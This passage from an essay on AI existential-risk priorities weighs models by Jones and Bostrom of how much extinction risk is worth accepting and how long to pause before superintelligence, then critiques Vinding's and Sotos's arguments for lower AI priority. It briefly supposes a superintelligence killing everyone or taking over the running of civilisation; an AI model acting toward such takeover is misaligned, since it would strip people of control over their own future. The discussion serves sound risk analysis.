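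In a second model, the risk is taken once instead of every year, and AI halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
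| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer life matters more than wealth in the last two rows, and a simple calculation shows most of its effect. After allowing for births, Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year and adds the death rate of 1 per cent, so the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 75 per cent chance of 67 years is worth the same as a certain 50, so a 25 per cent risk is acceptable before counting any extra consumption.

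These figures apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that investment in safety might lower the risk, and that it may be best to wait until the risk has fallen. Houlden (2024) extended the model in a forum post to let society pause, and after his code was corrected in August 2025, pausing was best in some cases. Willingness to accept a high risk is also a poor reason to ignore it. Patients who would accept a 25 per cent chance of dying in an operation would still pay a lot for a surgeon who could reduce it to 5 per cent.

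Bostrom uses surgery as his main comparison. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and would have about 1,400 with it, if medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

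(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means a risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

When Bostrom models a delay during which safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most. A long wait adds little if safety improves very fast, because the risk is soon low, or very slowly, because the risk barely falls. The best delay is longer if people care less about distant years or dislike gambling with their lives. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it.

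His basic timing model probably overstates the cost of a short delay, because it gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. At that rate, if AI had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk to about 18 per cent. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, about 0.76 per cent of the world's population. At that death rate, cutting the risk to about 19.5 per cent would be enough.

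In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and he says in the forum version that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. Even among people now alive, the old and the very ill have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

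For someone who also counts future generations, the main drawback of a short delay is that another catastrophe might happen first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds up Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers apart from AI, and gets about 8 per cent this century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than that. Jones shows that concern for the future doesn't always favour caution. In his model, if AI halves death rates and people barely discount the future, risks above 90 per cent are acceptable because so many future people would live longer. But this again compares AI now with no AI ever, and future people could have the same long lives if AI came a few years later and more safely.

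Much of the attention AI safety needs would not delay anything. Even Bostrom's short pause would require reliable tests and someone able to enforce it, and he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### Other causes that might deserve the effort more

People who accept all this might still do more good by working on something else. Vinding, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 reply to an essay by Lukas Gloor, argues that writers on superintelligence confuse cognitive ability with the ability to achieve goals. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. Many machines already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double a couple of times at most. Computing power has grown exponentially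 for decades while economic growth has slowed slightly. Vinding therefore recommends more research into what altruists should prioritise before they settle on AI.

His argument casts more doubt on explosive growth than on replacement. A machine could take control without faster cars or better power stations if people let it run the ones they have. His point about other uses of the same effort is good, but how much it matters depends on the marginal return. At most a few thousand people work on AI safety, so a society could hire many more without giving up much work on other problems.

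Reasons for giving AI low priority can also go out of date. An earlier forum post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. By January 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero had done so in less than 24 hours. Vinding fairly replied that AlphaZero relied on decades of work on hardware and algorithms, and that it won only 28 of 100 games against a leading chess program and drew the rest. Still, a reader who had relied on the post's doubt would have had to reconsider within a few years.

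Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, gives biotechnology priority over superintelligence. He argues that a mind that can't communicate or act on the world is harmless, so the danger lies in the tools it controls. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in two years. People with specialised software may soon be able to design a plague without help from a superintelligence.

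Sotos supports this with a calculation. Suppose 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. The median time until one of them does so is

ln 2 ÷ (3,000 × 0.000001) ≈ 231 years.

Adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one biologist shortens this time by only 28 days, or by less than seven hours if there are 30,000 biologists.

The result depends on treating the machine as about as dangerous as one person. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance per year of ending civilisation, which would add as much risk as about 50,000 more biologists. He thinks the world is likely to have that many dangerous people before it has such a machine. But if the machine arrived when there were only his original 3,000 biologists, the median time until civilisation ends would fall from 231 years to about 13, and the machine would account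 for about 94 per cent of the yearly risk. He adds that a machine can add little to the risk if people are already almost certain to destroy themselves. Ord's estimates imply that this is far from certain, since he puts the risk this century at about 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 10 per cent from AI.

Sotos is right that making dangerous tools harder to misuse would help against both people and machines. Stricter checks on orders for dangerous DNA, for example, would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. But his calculation covers only the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. More intelligent agents could also take over the running of civilisation and leave everyone alive. A biologist with a virus couldn't do that, and safer laboratories wouldn't prevent it.
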